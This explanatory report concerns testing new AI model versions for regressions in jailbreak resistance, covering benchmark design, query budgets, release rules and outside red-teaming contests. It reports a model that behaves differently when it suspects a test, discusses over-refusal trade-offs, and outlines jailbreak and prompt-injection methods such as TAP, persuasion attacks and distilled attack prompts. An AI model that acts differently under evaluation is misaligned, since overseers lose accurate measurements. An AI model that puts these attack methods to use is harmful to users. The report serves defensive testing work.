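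Recognising a test had a limited measurable effect on the model's behaviour. In 3 of 20 evaluations, Meta found a statistically significant difference between replies that expressed suspicion of a test and those that did not. One of these evaluations includes questions that cannot be answered from the information given. In it, the model correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it expressed suspicion and 57% when it did not. But only 8.5% of its replies expressed suspicion, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about two points. Meta cautions that some other feature of the questions could have caused both the suspicion and the better answers. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the measured recognition rates are lower limits.

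None of these figures comes from a test of refusals under jailbreaks, and they don't show that Muse Spark would refuse fewer attacks from real users. Recognition may also matter less for frozen prompts than for other tests. A real attacker who copies a public jailbreak sends the same words as the tester, so both messages contain the same clues. If the model refuses because the message looks like a jailbreak, it will probably refuse the attacker too. The danger is greater when the clue lies outside the attack, such as in an unusual system prompt that appears only in tests.

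A suite could miss a regression if the new version recognises tests more often than the old one did. Suppose the old version never recognises tests and refuses 98% of attacks, while the new version refuses every attack it recognises as a test but only 95% of the others. If the new version recognises 20% of the suite, its measured refusal rate is 96%, and the team sees a two-point fall when the real one is three points. If it recognises 80% of the suite, its measured rate is 99%, and the regression looks like a one-point improvement.

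A developer can check for this by counting how often each version's reasoning expresses suspicion and comparing refusal rates with and without it. Outsiders often can't, because companies don't release their models' full reasoning, which is why Meta could not run the same comparison on its competitors' models. An outside tester can at least write some prompts in the style of real conversations, keep them private, and see whether the model does worse on them than on similar public ones.

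### Renewing a suite with Jailbreak Distillation

Replacing old prompts by hand is slow. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate most of the work. The method runs compute-intensive attack searches while building the benchmark, then tests every model on the same fixed set of prompts.

The researchers started with 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and four small open-weight models, which they used only to develop the benchmark. They ran four documented attack methods, including TAP and a persuasion attack, on every goal with each model, which produced a large pool of candidate prompts. They then counted how many of the four models each candidate jailbroke, selected 500 prompts and sent them to ten other models.

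They tried several ways of selecting the 500 prompts. One was to take the prompts that had broken the most development models. Another was to go through the goals in turn, taking the best remaining prompt for each. A third was to take the best prompt for every goal, then fill the remaining places with the most successful prompts overall. The table compares these with a random selection from the pool and with the plain HarmBench requests. The middle column gives the number of model pairs, out of 45, that were clearly separated, meaning the 95% confidence intervals for their attack success rates did not overlap.

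| Benchmark | Average attack success rate | Pairs told apart | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 | 100% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |
| Combined selection | 80.3% | 34 | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts raised the average success rate by almost 29 points over a random selection, even though none of the ten models was used to choose them. A version with conversation attacks reached 78.1% with the combined selection. The method doesn't seem to favour particular model families. When the researchers removed the Llama models from development and rebuilt the benchmark, the success rate against a much larger Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

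The prompts that break the most models are a poor choice for a regression test. If 81.8% of them succeed against the old version, that version passes only about 91 of the 500, and only those 91 can produce negative flips. The prompts that break the most models also distinguished fewer pairs of models than the random selection did, because most models failed most of them. To detect regressions, a team should select prompts that break some development models and not others, and include many that its current version resists.

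If a team renews the suite by running the same attack methods again, it gets new prompts built with old techniques. This helps if a model has memorised the old wording, but it leaves the same gaps in coverage. The team has to add newly published methods to fill those gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that adding methods and development models made the benchmark more effective, but they say it doesn't replace red-teaming, in which testers attack a model directly.

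It can't, because nobody has adapted the prompts in a distilled benchmark to the model under test, even if the prompts are new. In one of their results, the distilled prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a Llama 3 model that appears to be the one trained with Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues broke that defence on 100% of HarmBench behaviours with attacks adapted to it.

### Linking an old edition to a new one

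Replacing a suite's prompts makes results harder to compare over time. Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark with none of the prompts from the first and ranked the same ten models on both. The rankings had a correlation of 0.822, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. That is good enough for a rough ranking but less reassuring for a team that replaces its suite between two releases, because models with similar scores are the most likely to swap places, and successive versions of a model often have similar scores. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether the new benchmark is harder overall.

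A team can link two editions of the suite by keeping some prompts in both, for example 200 of the 500 in each. Makers of standardised exams reuse questions in the same way to compare one year's paper with another's.

| | Version A, old edition | Version B, new edition |
|---|---|---|
| 200 shared prompts | 10 failures (5.0%) | 10 failures (5.0%) |
| 300 other prompts | 10 failures (3.3%) | 35 failures (11.7%) |
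| All 500 prompts | 20 failures (4.0%) | 45 failures (9.0%) |

The overall failure rate more than doubled, most likely because the new prompts are harder. Both versions fail the same number of shared prompts, and version B fails the new prompts more than twice as often as the shared ones.

However, the table would look the same if the update had weakened the model only against the newer attacks. The link is valid only if a change in resistance to old attacks reflects a change in resistance to new ones, which is often uncertain. The team would have to run version A on the 300 new prompts to check. If about 35 of them succeed, there is no sign of a regression. If only 12 succeed, version B is much weaker than version A against the new attacks, and the shared prompts did not reveal it.

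The shared prompts should cover every technique family in the suite, and the team should keep them out of training. If version B were trained on them, it would fail fewer of them, and the team would wrongly conclude that the model had improved and that the new prompts were unusually hard. The team also has to score both sets of replies with the same judge.

The overlap between editions of the suite shrinks with each renewal. If a team replaces the oldest fifth of its 500 prompts each time, neighbouring editions share 400 prompts, but editions five renewals apart share none. The team can then compare those editions only through the ones in between, and the errors add up. It is safer to store the retired prompts and keep the old model version running, so that the team can test both model versions on both editions. An outside tester can't do this once the company withdraws the old version, and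 can then compare the two versions only on any prompts the editions share.

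## How should a team divide its effort between the two?

For an ordinary update, a team can reasonably use about 40% of its queries on the known-attack suite, 50% on a search for new attacks and 10% on replaying the attacks that the search finds. It should run the suite first, because the suite compares the two versions directly and the results can guide the search. Researchers have tested some of the steps below, such as repeating each prompt and comparing versions item by item, but the order of the steps and the division of queries are advice based on reasoning.

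### The procedure

1. Run the suite on both versions, with several replies per prompt and the same settings and judge.
2. Sort the negative flips by technique family and read the replies behind them.
3. Search for new attacks on the new version, with a minimum number of attempts for each family.
4. Replay every successful attack several times on both versions.
5. Label each find as a regression, an older weakness newly found, or unresolved.
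6. Store each find as a frozen prompt and also as a technique to reword in later tests.
7. Hide some of the stored items from the people who train the model.

Re-running a fixed test can reveal a regression early enough to fix it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from late October, about three weeks before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio, an outside tester, gave an early variant of the model a set of biology requests about evading screening. The variant rarely refused them, although earlier pre-release models had refused such requests even with OpenAI's separate filters switched off. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request.

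GPT-6.2 Astra refused these requests throughout when the production filters were on, so testing only the finished product would have missed the regression. A team should therefore run at least part of its suite with those filters off. The perfect score after the fix is weaker evidence, because OpenAI knew which task the model had failed and the improvement may not extend to other requests.

Sorting by technique also matters for the search. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other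 copy in 11. Chance could explain that difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the experiment's four set-ups.

The researchers attribute this to the tools reusing tricks that had worked. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A team should count the techniques it has found rather than the successful prompts.

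The replay in step four needs a control, because it uses attacks chosen for working on the new version. If the team kept the attacks it found when it released the old version, it can replay those on both versions. If 30 of 50 attacks found on the new version fail on the old one, and 30 of 50 found on the old version fail on the new one, the update has closed about as many weaknesses as it has opened. This comparison works only with old attacks that the developer has kept out of training, and both searches should have used the same attacker and budget.

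Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) recommends storing the attack exactly as the tester sent it, including spaces, encoding and earlier messages, along with the unsafe reply and a definition of a safe one. Braintrust sells software for this purpose, and its guide offers advice rather than test results. The team should also record the technique so it can test the fix against other wordings.

### What 10,000 queries can detect

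| Part of the test | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Suite | 400 prompts × 5 replies × 2 versions | 4,000 |
| Search | 100 harmful goals × 50 attempts on the new version | 5,000 |
| Replay | 50 finds × 10 replies × 2 versions | 1,000 |

Suppose the suite has 20 prompts from each of 20 technique families, and the old version resists them all. The update then gives every prompt in one family a 10% chance of working on each try. McNemar's test needs at least six negative flips to detect a regression. If a prompt counts as flipped when any of its replies is harmful, the family has about a 1% chance of producing six or more flips with one reply per prompt, and about an 89% chance with five.

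The suite can also detect a slight weakening across all the families it contains, though it gives no information about other families. If every prompt's chance of working rises from zero to 0.4% per reply, the suite as a whole will show six or more flips about 80% of the time.

The search can find such a family. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, 50 attempts at each of the 100 goals would break about 40 of them. At 0.1%, they would break about five. Two attempts per goal from each of the 20 families would use 40 of the 50, leaving ten to follow up whatever works or try something new. If all 5,000 attempts fail, the success rate per attempt is probably below 0.06%, but that estimate applies only to that attacker, those goals and that mix of techniques.

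The replay identifies which finds are regressions. If an attack works 80% of the time on the new version and never on the old one, ten replies from each will almost always show a clear difference. If it works only 30% of the time on the new version, they will show a clear difference in about 15% of cases. The old version can also resist an attack ten times in a row when the attack's true success rate is as high as 26%. When the difference is unclear, the team should label the find as unresolved and repeat the replay if the harm is serious.

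A search needs more model calls than a benchmark with the same number of queries, because another model usually has to write each attack. A judge also has to score each reply. With these calls included, splitting the 10,000 queries evenly takes about 25,000 calls, 15,000 of them for the search. Conversations further reduce the number of attempts, since 50 queries allow only ten conversations of five messages each.

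### Why not spend nearly everything on one method?

The main argument for search is that a suite can't reveal a weakness to attacks it doesn't contain. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that benchmarks with fixed goals and attacks that don't adapt create a false sense of security. He reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks found in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. Since at least half did not, attacks collected elsewhere can't fully replace a search on the team's own model. Zou is a founder of Gray Swan, which runs such contests as part of its business. High success rates in a contest also don't show that an update made a model worse.

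The argument for the suite is that it shows whether a new version is worse than the old one, which a team needs to know at release. It also tests the attacks that unskilled people are most likely to use. *Security Stress Test* reports that an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and that low-skill attackers broke the model 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A team would waste effort searching for new attacks on a model that an old one still breaks.

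Adding queries to either the suite or the search helps less as their number grows. Going from five replies per prompt to ten would take another 4,000 queries and let the suite reliably detect a general weakening as small as 0.2% per reply, down from 0.4%. The same queries could be used to try 20 undocumented or recently published techniques 200 times each. But a search that keeps rewording one trick also gains little from more attempts. The suite should have enough queries to detect a change that would affect the release, and the search should have most of the rest.

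How much is enough depends on the update. The figures in this table are a judgement, not the result of an experiment.

| Update | Suite | Search | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the system prompt | 8,000 (10 replies per prompt) | 1,000 (50 goals × 20 attempts) | 1,000 (50 finds) |
| Fine-tune | 4,000 (5 replies per prompt) | 5,000 (100 goals × 50 attempts) | 1,000 (50 finds) |
| New base model | 2,400 (3 replies per prompt) | 6,500 (130 goals × 50 attempts) | 1,100 (55 finds) |

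Editing the system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so the previous search is still informative and the team mainly needs a precise comparison. The team should also run a short search, because a new system prompt can make replies far more dangerous. Shamsi and colleagues found this with wording chosen to have that effect.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's resistance to attacks in areas unrelated to the training examples, so the team should choose some search goals close to the subject of the training and others far from it. If the training examples include refusals of stored attacks, the hidden items matter more than the rest of the suite.

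A new base model requires the most searching for new attacks. It may understand languages, codes or long instructions that the old one couldn't, and the last search never tested those abilities. People should also label a fresh sample of its replies to check the judge.

A product can change every day, and few teams could run 10,000 queries on each update. Braintrust suggests running the most serious cases after every change in behaviour or permissions and the full suite before major releases. It also recommends scheduled runs for products built on a hosted model, because the provider may change the model without warning.

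### When should a result stop a release?

Braintrust advises blocking a change if even one safety-critical case regresses, and using agreed thresholds for milder failures. This makes sense when a single answer could do great harm, since a good average on the other cases would not make up for it. But the rule needs three safeguards.

The first is that a person reads each severe failure before it stops a release. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would raise about 20 false alarms in the new version's 2,000 replies to the suite.

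The team should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing less. If a model gives a severely harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, 2,000 replies have an 18% chance of including one. Adding the search brings the total to 7,000 replies and raises the chance to 50%.

The response to a severe attack should also depend on whether it works on the old version. If it works equally well on both versions, delaying the new one leaves users with a model that has the same fault. The team should fix both, and delay the new version if its greater abilities would make the attack more dangerous. If the attack works only on the new version, delaying the release protects people.

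To apply such a rule, a team needs a definition of "severe". The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale for jailbreaks, open for public comment until 21 December 2026, may become a common definition. A team may also want a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the old version, because a new model can be no worse than a weak predecessor and still be unsafe. FAR.AI has published such a standard, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes as built entirely from defences that other developers already use.

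For milder failures, a threshold has to allow for chance. In the worked budget, each family has 20 prompts with five replies each, or 100 replies. A single prompt going from no harmful replies to four would break Cisco's three-point rule.

According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco also wants a manual review when a model's attack success rates for single messages and conversations differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models it tested exceeded that limit. This rule can identify a model whose single-message results are misleading, but it doesn't compare one version with the next. A model with a constant gap of 20 points would trigger a review at every release, while a model with a gap under 15 points would not trigger one even if both rates rose by 10 points.

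Testing many families separately makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but McNemar's test would then need ten flips in one direction instead of six. In the earlier example, where prompts in one family work 10% of the time, the chance of detecting the regression would fall from 89% to 27%.

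A better method is to retest any family that fails the first test, using fresh replies. Retesting a family of 20 prompts takes 200 queries, which the team can free up by replaying ten fewer attacks. If a family has to fail both tests, the chance of any false alarm among the 20 families falls to about 5%, while the chance of detecting the regression is still about 79%. These figures assume that the judge is accurate.

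*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, shows why a team should look at results for individual scenarios but also confirm them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals for that scenario were wide (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%), and picking the most striking of 21 scenarios is likely to exaggerate the difference. More runs in that scenario would give a better estimate.

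### Checking for over-refusal

A developer can improve a model's score on almost any jailbreak test by training it to refuse more, so the team also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The budget above includes none, but cutting the suite from five replies per prompt to four frees 800 queries, enough to send 400 harmless prompts once to each version.

Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark is built this way. Experienced testers wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, 500 of which are public. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it, and four to seven yes-or-no questions about what the reply reveals. Three language models answer the questions. The risk score is the percentage of a prompt's questions that at least two models answer "yes", averaged across the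 harmful prompts.

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) | 54.89 | 1.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (06-05) | 61.68 | 1.58% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, the risk score rose by 25 points and refusals of harmless prompts fell by almost 17. A team would have needed both harmful and harmless prompts to see this trade-off, because either set alone would have shown only a severe regression or only a great improvement. The next version, Claude Sonnet 4, recovered more than half of the lost safety with hardly any extra refusals of harmless prompts, so greater safety did not require a return to the old level of over-refusal.

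By contrast, the risk score rose by nearly seven points between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro while over-refusal did not fall, so greater permissiveness toward harmless requests does not explain the change. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The scoring may be biased, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are two of the three models that judge the replies.

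AI agents need a similar check on whether they still complete users' tasks. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more hijackings than the researchers' own defence, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. The filter had discarded whole documents along with the malicious instructions in them.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do

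OpenAI uses both fixed tests and search. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static jailbreak tests and on jailbreaks that take several messages. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from human testers, and reported safer replies with no increase in unnecessary refusals. Comparing models on testers' requests follows the same principle as storing attacks from a search.

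For the next release, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is direct evidence that a developer looks for such regressions and acts on them, though the statement doesn't specify which kind of test revealed them.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also reports an adaptive search against two versions of a model. The attackers were trying to extract the model's private reasoning, not to get harmful help. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer version also had updated safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much the model itself improved.

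Anthropic's models have been tested on a fixed set of prompt injections from Gray Swan, which contains 1,130 attacks after duplicates were removed. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test of web browsing, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 alone and in none of 129 scenarios with extra safeguards. As with SecureBio's tests, a team needs results both with and without the safeguards to know whether the model or its safeguards have changed.

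In its report on Gemini 2.5, Google described scoring safety automatically and then having people review the flagged replies. Gray Swan, an outside tester, has newer results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%.

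### From live contests to repeatable tests

Gray Swan launched the tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It uses a method close to the procedure above, at a much larger scale. Members of the public attack anonymous models in contests, and Gray Swan draws on these attacks for its tests. Its researchers write the benchmarks, keep the items private so that they stay out of training data, and run them on new models.

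In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants broke any model. They presumably used far fewer distinct techniques than there were breaks, so Gray Swan has to remove duplicates before the attacks can make a useful test.

Developers take part in this work, which tests their own models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one of the contests, and their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with British and American government testers. NIST, the American standards agency, calls such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

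Few teams could afford to copy the method in full. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the newest version of the contest platform. The published results are free, but a developer that sees only each model's overall rate can't count negative flips or replay the attacks that caused them, so it still needs its own suite.

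The tracker's rates also depend on the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The single-attempt rates for Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Gray Swan has commercial interests in the results. It is releasing 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, and the tracker includes a result for an Nvidia model protected by Cygnet, Gray Swan's own defence. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has at least published unfavourable results for its partner. Without Cygnet, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in the prompt injection test, with an attack success rate of 94.3% within 15 attempts.
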